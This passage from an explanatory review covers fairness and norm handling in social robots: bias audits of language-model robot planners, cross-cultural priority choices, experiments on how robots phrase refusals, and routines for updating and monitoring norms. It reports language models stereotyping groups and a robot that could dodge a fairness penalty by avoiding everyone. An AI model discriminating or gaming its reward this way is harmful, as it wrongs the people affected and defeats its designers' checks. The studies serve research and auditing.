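2. Software sorts the encounters into clusters of similar behaviour, without using any information about who the people were.
3. The software measures how strongly each cluster is associated with a protected characteristic, such as age, gender, race or disability.
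4. If the association exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm or reduces the robot's reward for that behaviour.
5. The robot retrains with the changed reward, and the process starts again.

For example, suppose a robot has 1,000 encounters, 100 of them with wheelchair users. One cluster contains 80 encounters in which the robot misjudged someone's speed and cut in front of them, and 48 of those involved wheelchair users. The robot therefore cut in front of 48 per cent of wheelchair users and under 4 per cent of everyone else. Nobody instructed it to treat wheelchair users differently, but it may have trained on recordings with no wheelchairs in them.

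Hurtado and colleagues illustrate the idea with imagined robots, such as a cleaner and a guide in a shopping mall, rather than a trial. They acknowledge that a robot's owner rarely knows people's demographic details. Without them, clusters can still prompt a person to take a closer look, but the software can't penalise a bias against a group it can't identify. Having the robot guess people's race or religion from camera images to measure bias would create another problem.

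The log will also omit anyone the robot failed to detect. Hundt and colleagues cite audits in which the software that robots use to find people was more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. An audit that relies on the robot's log could therefore overlook the people the robot treats worst, so somebody should compare the log with an independent recording or an observer's notes. A robot that loses reward for unequal distances could also avoid the penalty by staying far from everyone, which is the equivalent of the 315 extra reminders.

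### Telling a language model who someone is

Robots that use a language model as their planner may start out with prejudices the model absorbed from text. Hundt and colleagues (*International Journal of Social Robotics*, 2025) tested this by adding a personal detail to the instructions for a robot's task. For example, they told the model that it could stand close to a person, at a moderate distance or far away, and that it was now meeting a German. They then measured the probability the model gave each option. Robot planners commonly pick the most probable one.

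Nine prompts asked the model to judge one person. It had to choose a facial expression (from two lists of emotions), the distance to keep and the distance the person would prefer, a level of trust in a factory colleague, a security risk, a priority for rescue, how clean the person's home should be, and how clean their office would be. The other seven asked it to choose one of two people to do a chore, such as cooking or carrying a heavy box, or to receive help in a hotel or museum. The personal details covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age, and the researchers tried every detail with every task.

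The two models in this part of the study were GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and Mistral 7B v0.1. Some of their worst answers were:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Facial expression | Sadness on seeing blind, paralysed or Palestinian people | Disgust on seeing Christian, Jewish, Muslim or Iraqi people, and fear on seeing Arab people |
| Trust in a colleague | Low for blind, mute, paralysed and "gypsy" people | Low for Black, Nigerian and Vietnamese people, among others |
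| State of someone's office | Dirty for teenagers, people with ADHD and "gypsy" people | Dirty for Black people |
| Distance someone would prefer | Far for autistic people | Far for Jewish people and atheists |

When GPT-3.5 had to pick someone to carry a heavy box, it nearly always chose the non-disabled person, whatever the other person's disability, even though a deaf person, for example, can carry a box just as well. It usually chose the non-disabled person to cook dinner too, and it tended to ask women to do the laundry.

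Both models gave low rescue priority more often to groups such as white people and cisgender men. The researchers see this as mostly positive, because disasters tend to hit other groups harder. That reasoning makes sense for deciding which district to search first, but a robot choosing which of two injured people to help first should decide based on their injuries.

GPT-3.5's answers depended heavily on which word was used for an ethnic group. It expected a dirty office from a "gypsy" person but not from a Romani one, though the two words refer to the same people. In the hotel, it preferred helping a white guest over an "African-American" one, but preferred helping a "Black" guest over a white one. Its preference for white guests across all the ethnic groups was only 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, so it looked almost unbiased on average.

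Combining personal details also produced unexpected results. GPT-3.5 predicted a dirty office for a white man with ADHD but not for a Black man with ADHD. Mistral 7B gave "dirty" a higher probability for a Black Jewish man than for a Jewish man, and a slightly higher one still for a Black Jewish man who was also disabled. An auditor who checked race, religion and disability one at a time would miss both patterns.

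No robot moved in these tests, and the researchers put the personal details into the prompts. They argue that such details could reach a real planner through conversation, through camera software that guesses them, or through a designer who thinks they will help. They also made a judgement in counting the most negative option in each task as harmful. An autistic person might well want the robot to keep its distance, and finding out would require a measure of burden, which means asking autistic people.

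Newer models have long since replaced both of these, which matters when reading headlines about the study. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) describes such robots as "currently unsafe" for general use and mentions the expression of disgust, which came from Mistral 7B. The study is good evidence that a planner can discriminate when it knows who someone is, but it can't reliably show how often current planners do.

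Some newer research suggests the problem persists. *Large language models' complicit responses to illicit instructions across socio-legal contexts* reports that language models were more likely to help with illicit requests when the user was described as elderly (in a Chinese legal setting), as belonging to a racial minority (in an American one), as having no religion, or as working in a low-prestige job. The models' written reasoning linked these users to stereotypes about warmth and competence. The study tested chatbots, not robots, but it shows that counting refusals can be a misleading way to check fairness. Fewer refusals would look like better treatment, even though the help could get these users into trouble.

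### Whom to help first

A robot that can serve only one person at a time has to choose, even if it knows nothing about race or religion. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, wrote nine scenarios in which a robot must decide whom to help first:

| Setting | Many or few | Young or old | Higher or lower status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Therapy for three residents with dementia or for one | Comfort for an autistic child or a grandparent with dementia | Rehabilitation for a CEO or a homeless patient |
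| Education | Tutoring for five failing students or for two | The only respirator for a student in their 20s or one in their 70s | The last robotics kit for a prize-winning student or an ordinary one |
| Public services | Evacuation of three wheelchair users or of one | A welfare application for a young adult or an older one | The last ticket for a celebrity or an ordinary traveller |

In each of the nine scenarios, whoever has to wait suffers a comparable harm. The researchers gave each scenario to GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in four versions, written in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. They used four kinds of prompt and ran each combination 100 times, for a total of 57,600 decisions. The runs date from April 2025, so these models are also out of date. The appendix gives the DeepSeek model's identifier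 as "deepseek-chat", which was DeepSeek's name for V3 at the time, so the results may not describe R1 at all.

For comparison, Ng and Kasneci used the Moral Machine, the online experiment about driverless cars. In 2016 and 2017, about 2.3 million people made some 40 million choices about whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. From these choices, its researchers estimated how much each attribute, such as being young, raised a character's chance of being spared in each country. The project's website then rescales the estimates across 117 countries:

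score = (country's effect − smallest effect) / (largest effect − smallest effect)

The four countries' scores were:

| Preference for sparing | US | Mexico | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Younger people | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Higher-status people | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Japan's score of 0.00 means that it had the weakest preference for saving the larger group, but Japanese participants were still about 37 percentage points more likely to spare the larger group than the smaller one. Ng and Kasneci describe 0.50 as the median country, but under the formula 0.50 is halfway between the weakest and strongest preferences, which may not be where the median country falls.

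A score on this scale isn't a percentage of choices, so the researchers compared only rankings. Four countries make six pairs, and the measure, a version of Kendall's tau, is

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Suppose a robot chooses the larger group 90 times out of 100 in the US, 80 in China, 70 in Mexico and 60 in Japan. It puts China and Mexico in the wrong order and the other five pairs of countries in the right order, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. A perfect match scores 1 and a complete reversal scores −1. Tied pairs count only in the denominator, so a robot that behaves the same way in every country scores 0.

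With only four countries, one good score means little. Four of the 24 possible rankings score 0.67 or more, so a model that ranked the countries at random would do that well one time in six. The study's strength comes from pooling 144 sets of rankings.

### What the models chose

Overall agreement was close to zero, at 0.086. It was 0.315 for Mistral Large, 0.069 for Gemini, 0.009 for GPT-4o and −0.051 for the DeepSeek model. In 52 per cent of the combinations of model, scenario, language and prompt, the model gave the same answer all 100 times.

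Ng and Kasneci report that the models did nearly twice as well in English and Spanish as in Chinese and Japanese. That result depends heavily on what counts as doing well. Their stricter standard requires a country's answers to fit the ranking more often than not, and also to choose the group that people favoured in the Moral Machine at least half the time. Their figures also allow a comparison without the second condition:

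| Version | Fits the ranking and chooses the favoured group at least half the time | Fits the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| US, English | 31% | 39% |
| Mexico, Spanish | 32% | 40% |
| China, Chinese | 19% | 37% |
| Japan, Japanese | 17% | 44% |

The gap disappears under the looser standard, and Japanese ranks highest. The stricter standard is harder to meet for China and Japan, which rank below the US and Mexico in all three kinds of dilemma. A model that always helps the larger group in English can pass if it does so less often in other languages. In Japanese, it has to favour the larger group less often than in English, but at least half the time.

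Results varied more by dilemma. When the groups differed in size, the models mostly helped the larger one everywhere, especially in the smoke-filled hotel. GPT-4o showed no net sign of following or reversing the countries' ranking in 83 per cent of its results on these dilemmas.

Age produced the most disagreement between models. Mistral Large matched the ranking in 85 per cent of cases, while GPT-4o and Gemini did so in only 27 per cent. In Chinese, the models strongly favoured the autistic child over the grandparent in 14 of 16 cases, but leaned towards the older person in 13 of 16 when the choice concerned a welfare application. This shift could reflect a sensible distinction between comfort and welfare, or just the details of the two stories, since each combination of setting and dilemma had only one story.

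The results for status were the oddest. In 9 of 16 combinations of language and prompt, GPT-4o never chose the CEO over the homeless patient, yet in 14 of 16 it always chose the celebrity over the ordinary traveller. Across the three status dilemmas in English, the DeepSeek model chose the higher-status person 3 per cent of the time on average, and Gemini did so 90 per cent of the time. A hospital could therefore reverse its robot's priorities by switching suppliers, without anyone deciding to change them.

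The prompts made less difference than a designer might hope, with one exception:

| Prompt | Agreement with the ranking | Same answer all 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario only | 0.051 | 59% |
| Names the country and asks for decisions that reflect local values | 0.051 | 67% |
| Also asks for step-by-step reasoning | −0.079 | 27% |
| Also describes what people in that country tend to prefer | 0.319 | 57% |

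Telling a model to reflect Japanese values did not help on average. Asking it to reason made its answers more varied, but not in the right order. The last prompt helped, but it nearly gave away the answer because the researchers wrote its descriptions to match each country's Moral Machine results. This hint raised the share of results that fitted the ranking from 31 to 81 per cent for status but lowered it from 46 to 25 per cent for group size, so the researchers doubt that the models were simply following it. The drop may only mean that the models' tendency to help the larger group was too strong for a hint to change.

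In Ng and Kasneci's study, option A was always the larger, younger or higher-status side, so a model that tends to pick the first option would seem to favour those people. Hundt and colleagues avoided this problem by running their pairs in both orders and averaging the results. Ng and Kasneci instead subtracted a fixed amount from every result and found that no pair of countries changed places, but subtracting the same amount from every figure can't change their order. The check therefore can't show whether a model's tendency to pick option A is stronger in some languages than others.

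### Should a robot put a CEO before a homeless patient?

The Moral Machine found that people in all 130 countries in its published data favoured higher-status characters to some degree. A robot that followed local preferences would therefore put the CEO first more often than not in every country, and most reliably where that preference was strongest.

One argument for calibrating robots to local preferences is that a robot's choices will reflect somebody's values in any case. If a hospital in Osaka leaves those choices to the robot's planning model, patients get whatever priorities the model learned from its training data, much of which comes from elsewhere. Reasonable people disagree about whether a robot should help three residents a little or one resident a lot, and about how much it should defer to older people. The people who live with the robot have a better claim to settle such questions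 than a company abroad, and a robot that ignores them may distribute help in a way they consider unfair.

The case for equal treatment is that some preferences shouldn't count, however many people hold them. Both patients in the scenario will lose mobility without rehabilitation, and being a CEO doesn't increase the medical need for it. Homeless people are also a small minority with little influence over how others see them, so letting the population decide gives the final say to people who will almost never be disadvantaged by the decision. Coggins and Steinert's example of segregation shows how unjust the result can be. The Moral Machine's players also had to choose between two sets of victims without being able to ask who needed help more or who had arrived first, which most hospitals would want to know.

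It isn't clear what calibration would mean for a single robot. If 60 per cent of people would choose the CEO, the robot could always choose the CEO, which ignores the other 40 per cent. Or it could choose the CEO 60 per cent of the time, but then it would be running a weighted lottery when nobody said they wanted the choice made at random.

Ng and Kasneci answer that the Moral Machine data describe what people prefer, not what a robot should do. They acknowledge that these preferences may reflect existing power structures, and that local norms may conflict with rights or anti-discrimination law. They say their audit is meant to help deployers and regulators see how a model behaves and decide where to impose a universal rule, where to adapt to local views and where to involve a person.

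This is the right way to use such data, but the study's own labels suggest a different use. The study calls a result "calibrated" when it follows the countries' ranking and leans towards the favoured group, and it orders the remaining categories by severity. A robot that tossed a fair coin between the CEO and the homeless patient in every country would have an expected agreement (τ) of zero. A robot that always helped the homeless patient, perhaps because the CEO can pay for treatment elsewhere, would also score zero, and no category would count that as a success. A buyer who treated τ as a fairness score would therefore mark robots down for treating people equally.

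The robot should treat people equally regardless of status, and a hospital can forbid it to consider status at all. Age is harder because it often stands in for something relevant, such as frailty, and it is better to ask about that factor directly. Local views deserve real weight in deciding whether to help many people or few. The hospital should get those views from its own patients and staff, because they will know more about dementia therapy than people who played an online game about car crashes in 2016.

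### Priority rules that people can see and challenge

If people will keep disagreeing about who should go first, a robot can at least be open about the rule it is using. *Designing for Disagreement* (Ng, 2026) proposes dividing the decision into three parts. The organisation defines a short menu of acceptable priority rules and excludes discriminatory ones. Authorised staff select one rule from the menu for each shift or place. Anyone the robot makes wait can challenge that decision, but can't change the rule on the spot.

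Ng's example is a guide robot in a busy station. Its menu has three rules: urgent needs first, first come first served, and priority for vulnerable people. Staff choose "urgent needs first" at the start of the shift. A tourist asks for directions just as a distressed person reports a lost wallet. The robot turns to the distressed person and tells the tourist that urgent needs come first and that it will be back next. If the tourist objects, by voice or by button, the robot explains briefly and can call staff. It also logs the rule, the delay, the objection and the outcome.

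This would have revealed GPT-4o's tendency to favour celebrities, because few stations would put "famous people first" on a menu or have a robot say it aloud. It also avoids letting every user adjust the robot's moral settings, which would mostly benefit the pushiest users.

Ng has not tested the proposal with users and acknowledges that some people will find it harder than others to lodge a challenge. A tourist about to miss a train may not bother, and one who doesn't understand the announcement won't know there is anything to challenge. If 30 of 300 local travellers object to waiting but only 1 of 100 foreign visitors does, the station shouldn't conclude that the foreign visitors are happier.

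A visible rule can also hide a biased judgement. Even under a fair-sounding rule such as "urgent needs first", the language model has to judge whose need is urgent, and it may rate a well-dressed man's lost wallet as more urgent than a homeless man's. The station could check by sending actors to the robot with the same problem and the same script, but different clothes and accents. If the robot treated 80 of 100 requests from one group as urgent and 60 of 100 from the other, the gap would be 20 percentage points, give or take about 12. Because the requests were identical, a difference in need could not explain the gap.

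## Handling violations and changing norms once the robot is in use

Suppose a visitor tells a hospital's delivery robot to bring him another patient's notes. Two folders lie on the desk, and the robot can't tell which one he means. It shouldn't bring either, but its reply also matters, because any nurses or patients who hear it will infer what the robot would do and perhaps what the hospital tolerates.

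### Questions that sound like consent

The robot might ask, "Do you mean the blue folder or the green one?" Dialogue software often asks such a question as soon as it detects an ambiguity, before any other program has checked whether the order is acceptable. But people rarely ask "which one?" unless they need to know, so the question implies that the robot is willing to bring at least one of the folders. If the visitor answers and the robot then refuses to bring the blue one, listeners may still think it would have brought the green one.

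In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) tested how such questions affect people who overhear them. Jackson's doctoral thesis, *Agency and Influence* (2022), gives the details. The final sample of 58 people watched an online video in which the robot Pepper says that a colleague's experiment has been running all night on one of two computers in the room. They rated from 1 to 7 how permissible it would be for Pepper to knock over one of the computers, and how permissible Pepper would think it was. Half then saw a person ask Pepper to inspect "the computer", and half saw the person ask it to knock the computer over. In both cases, Pepper asked whether the person meant the one on the left or the right. Everyone then gave the two ratings again.

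At first, viewers thought knocking over a computer was clearly wrong, giving it an average rating of about 2. After the second video, those who had seen the exchange about knocking it over moved about one standard deviation further towards "permissible" than the others on both questions. This means that a randomly chosen viewer from the first group would have moved further than one from the other group about 77 per cent of the time. An earlier experiment, in which 60 people read about a robot and an order to "destroy" a computer, had similar results.

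The two groups heard different orders as well as different questions, so the order itself may have changed people's minds. The person giving it seemed polite and sensible, and some viewers may have decided that the computer was already broken. Jackson acknowledges both possibilities. The experiment also measured only ratings given right afterwards, so we don't know how long the effect lasts or whether it changes what people do.

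### Checking before asking

To fix the problem, Jackson and Williams (2022) had the robot check every possible meaning of an order before it replies. The software simulates each one and rejects any that would break a rule or that the robot can't carry out. What happens next depends on how many are left:

- If there are several, the robot asks which of them the person meant, and doesn't mention the others.
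- If there is one, the robot says that it assumes the person meant that one, and does it.
- If there are none, the robot refuses and gives its reasons.

For example, if a robot that must not handle a fragile vase is told "Get the vase," it says it will get the plastic one and explains why it can't get the fragile one.

Jackson and Williams tested the third case with 80 people. Each watched a video in which someone alone in an office tells Pepper to steal "the cash box". In one version, Pepper asked whether the person meant the green box or the red one. In the other, it said it couldn't steal either box because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the refusal thought it less permissible for the robot to steal a box than people who saw the question did. The Bayes factor was about 19, meaning the data were about 19 times more likely if the refusal lowered the ratings than if it made no difference.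 The refusal also made Pepper seem more intelligent.

This is better evidence than the first experiment provided, because everyone heard the same order. But no group saw Pepper stay silent, so the question may have weakened the norm against stealing or the refusal may have strengthened it. The video with the question also ended before Pepper would have refused, and a refusal might have undone some of the damage.

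With this method, the robot may also fetch the wrong vase if there is a third one it can't see. Jackson suggests asking for confirmation when a mistake would be serious, which seems right for anything involving patients' notes. The check also depends on the robot recognising that a rule applies. This is harder with "bring me the folder", which is usually a reasonable thing to say to a delivery robot, than with "steal", which sounds wrong anywhere.

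If the robot's planner is a language model, engineers may not be able to tell whether it considers the rules before it asks a question. They can still give it orders that are both ambiguous and forbidden, and look at the first sentence of its reply.

### How firmly to refuse

A refusal can embarrass the person who gave the order. In politeness theory, this is a threat to "face", the self-image that people want others to accept. Jackson and colleagues argue that a robot should threaten face more when the violation is more serious.

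In their experiment, 58 people watched Pepper teach two students to play Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there was money in the absent student's wallet. Pepper replied with a doubtful question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"), with matching versions for the hint. Each viewer saw all four combinations of request and reply, and rated each reply on a scale from not harsh enough to too harsh.

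The question seemed about right for the hint, and the rebuke about right for the wallet. Viewers thought the rebuke was much too harsh for the hint, the only combination that clearly made them like Pepper less. There was weak evidence that the question was too gentle for the wallet, but using it there didn't make Pepper less likeable. A robot that can't judge how serious a violation is should therefore probably start gently. Neither reply changed how permissible people thought the request was, so a gentle reply needn't weaken a norm as long as it casts doubt on the request.

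The right tone may also depend on the robot's apparent gender. Jackson's later experiment with Nao, a smaller robot, suggests that people may view a refusal more favourably from a robot that presents as male than from one that presents as female. A company that adjusted each robot's refusals to please its users could therefore end up making its feminine robots more submissive.

### Why robots shouldn't hint

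People often soften criticism by joking or being vague. In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) tested whether robots should do the same. They asked 31 people from a university to play Riley, who is building a circuit with Sam and a robot. While Sam is out of the room, Riley asks the robot to hand over Sam's payment code, cheat on the task, agree that Sam is unqualified, or play a harmless prank. The robot could reply in four ways.

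Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don’t Ask Such Things* (2025), repeated the experiment online with 200 people, who watched videos instead of playing Riley. Their average ratings on scales from 1 to 7 were:

| Style of reply | Part of the reply | Likely to be effective | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | "No, that is absolutely wrong." | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Formal | "on this team, we don't ask such things" | 5.13 | 6.14 |
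| Familiar and teasing | "Hey friend" | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Vague | "What a thing to say." | 4.05 | 5.14 |

The two direct replies did better on both measures, as they had in the laboratory. One participant complained that the robot hadn't said yes or no: "it was just like 'dang wow u really asked that huh.'"

Each style had only one wording, though, and neither indirect reply contained a refusal. People may have disliked the lack of a refusal more than the indirectness. Pepper's doubtful question was also indirect, but it named the problem, and people thought it suited the request for a hint.

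Mott and colleagues recommend what they call bounded proportionality, in which the robot always speaks directly but adjusts its harshness to the violation. They would use the blunt reply for violations with material consequences, such as taking Sam's code, and the formal one for social violations, such as insulting Sam. The online results support directness more strongly than they support adjusting harshness. For perceived effectiveness, the data were about eight times more likely if the best reply didn't depend on the violation than if it did. The smaller laboratory study, however, found that the best reply did depend on the violation. Until someone settles the question, a clear, formal refusal seems a sensible default, with a blunter one for serious violations.

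### What reason to give

The delivery robot may have more than one reason to refuse. Bringing the notes would invade a patient's privacy, and the folder may also be too heavy for its arm. The visitor may conclude that a stronger robot would have helped him if it mentions only the weight, or overestimate how much it can lift if it mentions only privacy.

Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), asked 97 people which reasons they would prefer. In their videos, someone tells a Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto Gabbie, who is asleep. The cup is empty or contains water or hot coffee. Nao finds throwing much harder than pushing, and hot coffee would do the most harm. Each person saw three of the nine possible orders and chose among four refusals each time, making 291 choices:

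| Reason in the refusal | Choices |
|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 |
| It would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 |
| None | 20 |

People wanted the moral reason 89 per cent of the time, and this hardly depended on how wrong or difficult the order was. They disagreed about whether to add the practical reason. Some thought it weakened the moral one. Others wanted to know what the robot could do, or thought learning it couldn't do something would stop people asking again.

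The researchers had already told participants what Nao could do, so the practical reason told them little new. Participants also thought every order was fairly wrong, even the one to push an empty cup, so the results may not apply to minor breaches. Nor do the results show which refusal would work best on someone who wanted to misbehave. In the hospital, the robot could give the moral reason first and mention its weak arm only if the visitor might otherwise ask it to carry something heavy.

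### Who gave the robot this authority?

A well-phrased rebuke can still worry people. Mott and colleagues asked their 200 participants what else they would want to know before judging the robot in a real workplace. About 20 asked what data it collected or who would see it. Another 17 raised its ability to enforce its designers' norms, and 16 were concerned that the organisation might give it power over human workers. About 15 mentioned its makers' values or biases. The question didn't mention surveillance or power, so more people might have shared these concerns if asked about them directly.

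These answers make the robot's tone seem less important than its role. "We don't ask such things" is a mild remark if the robot doesn't store the conversation, but it is closer to a formal warning if the robot sends a transcript to Riley's manager. Before launch, the hospital should decide whether the robot reports violations, which ones, and to whom, and then tell everyone who works near it. The robot should not report most rude remarks.

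Saying nothing also has drawbacks, because people may take silence as approval and a reply can help both the offender and bystanders. Hanson and colleagues cite a narrative survey by Mott and Williams (2023) as evidence that people value proportionate replies partly because these replies give the offender a chance to reflect.

### Answering sexist abuse

People also abuse robots directly. If a robot with a feminine voice puts up with sexist insults, or apologises for them, it may suggest that women should do the same. Winkle, Melsión and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*, report that a robot could gain credibility with girls and reduce gender bias in boys by going against this expectation.

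Winkle, Jackson and colleagues, in *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse* (2022), repeated the work with adults in the United States, Sweden and Japan. According to Jackson's thesis, 225 people watched a video in which a young man swears at a female-presenting robot called Sara and says that girls belong in the kitchen. Sara gave one of three replies:

- She refused to engage: "I won't respond to that."
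- She argued: "That's not true, gender balanced teams make better robots."
- She hit back, calling him an idiot and saying she wouldn't want to work with him anyway.

People found Sara more credible when she gave a reasoned answer than when she refused to engage, but the evidence on replying with an insult was inconclusive. The abstract's claim that breaking gender norms makes robots more credible in all three countries is therefore better supported for reasoned answers than for insults.

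The researchers also asked participants which of four kinds of reply Sara should have given. The most popular choice in every country was to show some understanding of the man's frustration without apologising. In the US, 82 per cent of women and 63 per cent of men chose it, compared with 57 and 43 per cent in Japan. A retaliatory reply came second in the US and Sweden but last in Japan, where an apologetic reply came second. The options did not include the reasoned argument, so we don't know whether it would have been the most popular. The American participants also came from a single engineering school, so these figures are a poor guide to what a hospital's patients would prefer.

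Participants' views on whether it is important to encourage girls to study computer science shifted slightly after the video. The shift was about the same whichever reply they saw, so the researchers can't attribute it to Sara's wording. Seeing the abuse, or answering the same question twice, might have caused it.

### When a norm goes out of date

A robot that handles violations well can still uphold a norm that people have dropped. Coggins and Steinert give the example of handshakes during the COVID-19 pandemic. Health bodies and governments advised against them, and within a few weeks most people in Europe accepted that they shouldn't shake hands. A reception robot that had learned its greetings in 2019 would have kept offering its hand and carried germs from one visitor to the next.

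Norms more often change slowly and without an announcement. Office workers once had to dress formally, and leaders such as Steve Jobs and Mark Zuckerberg helped change this by wearing casual clothes in public. Researchers call people like them norm entrepreneurs. Twenty years ago, an ordinary employee who dressed that way would just have seemed to be breaking the rules.

Robots have difficulty learning from the first people who abandon a norm. Suppose one visitor in a hundred refuses to shake hands. She may be rude, she may have a sore wrist, or she may be doing what everyone will do next month. The robot's camera records the same thing in each case. If the robot treats her as a violator, it will be slow to change, and if it also reminds her of the custom, it may discourage others from joining her. If it copies her, it may drop a norm that the other 99 still care about.

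Other people's reactions can help show whether a norm still holds. If people frown at a colleague who doesn't shake hands, they probably still expect a handshake, but if they look relieved and keep their own hands in their pockets, the norm may be weakening. Some who frown may privately agree with her, so an anonymous survey is a useful check.

### An update rule and its mistakes

Engineers could have the robot update its norms by counting how often people follow them. In an invented example, an office robot offers its hand as long as people shake hands in at least 80 per cent of the greetings it observes. For most of the year the figure is 95 per cent. Then a bad flu season begins, and the figure drops to 60 per cent for four weeks.

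If the robot averages over the past year, and the number of greetings is the same each week, it gets

(48 × 95 + 4 × 60) / 52 ≈ 92 per cent

so it keeps offering its hand. After n weeks at 60 per cent, the average is 95 − 35n/52, which doesn't fall below 80 until week 23. By then the flu season will probably be over.

An average over the past four weeks falls to 77.5 per cent after only two weeks, and the robot stops. But visitors to the office could make it stop for the wrong reason. Suppose the office's regulars greet one another 120 times a week and shake hands in 114 of those greetings, or 95 per cent. For four weeks, a visiting group adds 70 greetings a week, all without handshakes. The robot then counts 114 handshakes in 190 greetings a week, or 60 per cent, although the regulars still shake hands as often as before.

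No choice of period solves this, because the robot needs to know why the figure fell. The office could count regulars and visitors separately, but a robot that recognises regulars has to store their faces or read their badges. It would be simpler for the robot to alert someone, who would probably already know about the flu or the visitors. Meanwhile, the robot could wait for people to offer their hands first, which does little harm if the norm still holds.

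The robot's own greetings can also distort the count. Suppose people shake hands in only 60 of 100 greetings with one another, but politely take the robot's hand 180 of the 200 times it offers. If the robot counts everything, it gets 240 handshakes in 300 greetings, or 80 per cent, and keeps offering its hand. To avoid treating politeness towards itself as evidence that the norm is popular, it should count only greetings between people.

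Tracking how often people follow a norm works for handshakes because little depends on them except people's comfort. It would be a bad way to maintain a norm that protects someone. The robot shouldn't interrupt a nurse who is counting out tablets, even if more and more staff do. And when health advice changes overnight, as it did in 2020, someone should be able to switch a norm off the same day, without waiting for the average to change.

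### How robots may change norms

Robots can also change norms. The experiments with Pepper are the most direct evidence in this section that a robot can affect what people judge permissible, but they measured ratings after a few minutes. Claims that robots change a community's norms over months or years rest mostly on argument. Coggins and Steinert describe several ways this could happen.

A robot could make an unpopular norm look popular, for example by addressing every doctor by title. This is plausible, but Coggins and Steinert offer no measurements of robots having this effect.

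A hospital could measure how a robot that uses people's titles affects how popular staff think that norm is. Suppose staff on a ward with the robot guess, on average, that 60 per cent of their colleagues support using titles, and six months later they guess 72 per cent. On a similar ward without a robot, the average guess rises from 60 to 63 per cent. If nothing else differed between the wards, the robot raised the guess by about 9 percentage points. If private support stayed the same on both wards, the robot made the norm look more popular without increasing support for it.

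Robots could also change what people regard as care. The sociologist Sherry Turkle argues that when companion robots stand in for human carers, lonely people may learn to accept simulated concern as good enough. Coggins and Steinert add that even a robot with a nurse's bedside manner would create new rules for everyone else. Patients would have to remember not to ask it for more painkillers, and nurses not to leave patients alone with it for long. The robot might not save staff any time.

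These arguments identify a real risk, but they don't show that people would be worse off. A robot that fetches water could give a nurse more time to sit with a patient, or a manager could use it as a reason to employ fewer nurses. The hospital can at least track how much time patients spend with people before and after the robot arrives. If that time falls, staff and patients should discuss whether they accept the change before it becomes normal.

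Finally, people may get used to giving curt orders. Voice assistants respond best to direct commands and don't need "please", and some scholars have reported that regular users pick up speech that sounds rude or odd to other people. Coggins and Steinert also cite a 2019 YouGov survey in which more than half of voice assistant users said they were rude to their assistants. This is evidence of how people talk to machines, but to find out whether the habit carries over to people, researchers would have to record how users speak to colleagues before and after they start using a robot, and compare them with people who don't use one.

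Some of these changes could be welcome. If a robot's firm answer to a sexist remark encouraged bystanders to object next time, most people would call that progress. But the company that chose the answer would have influenced a workplace's norms without a vote by anyone there, a concern shared by many participants in Mott and colleagues' study.

### A monitoring routine

The hospital needs enough information to detect these problems without using the robot to inform on people. For each encounter in which a norm made a difference, the log should record the time, the place, the norm, what the robot did, and whether anyone objected. It should also record the software version, so that engineers can tell whether an update changed the robot's behaviour. It doesn't need names, faces or full recordings. The hospital should delete individual entries after a fixed period, perhaps three months, and keep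 only the totals. Managers shouldn't be able to use the log to discipline staff, and staff representatives should be able to check that they don't.

Anyone the robot affects should be able to object, including visitors, cleaners and patients who have only overheard it. They need more than one way to do so, such as telling the robot, pressing a button, filling in a card or asking a relative to speak for them. At least one way should be anonymous and should not involve the robot, since some people will be avoiding it. Somebody should also ask them from time to time whether they have any objections, because few people complain about a machine that only makes them uncomfortable.

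A named person should keep the norm catalogue and respond when one of these things happens:

| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| Someone reports harm or humiliation | Suspend the norm that day and speak to the person |
| The law or health advice changes | Change the norm that day |
| A courtesy falls below 80 per cent over four weeks | Have the robot wait for people to act first, and ask staff why |
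| Objections rise well above their usual rate | Check which places and groups they come from |
| The supplier updates the planner | Rerun the test scenes, including ambiguous forbidden orders |
| A year has passed | Survey staff and patients anonymously |

"Well above" needs a number, or every busy week will cause an alarm. If people normally object to 1 per cent of greetings, the hospital should expect about four objections in 400. Ten or more would happen by chance less than one time in 100, so ten is a reasonable threshold for an investigation. A single serious complaint should still be enough, such as one from a woman whom the robot told to uncover her face in front of a full waiting room.

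After the review, the hospital should withdraw a norm if it is unlawful, if it burdens one group without a good reason, or if it is only a courtesy that most people no longer think anyone should follow. It should keep a norm that protects someone, even if the norm has become unpopular. When the evidence is unclear, the hospital can suspend the norm on one ward for a month and see whether anyone misses it.

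The catalogue should record each norm that the hospital withdraws, with the date and the reason, so that nobody restores it by accident when installing a new model. Engineers should then rerun the tests, because other norms may depend on the withdrawn one. For example, if every greeting in the catalogue begins with a handshake, a robot that has stopped offering its hand may not greet anyone.
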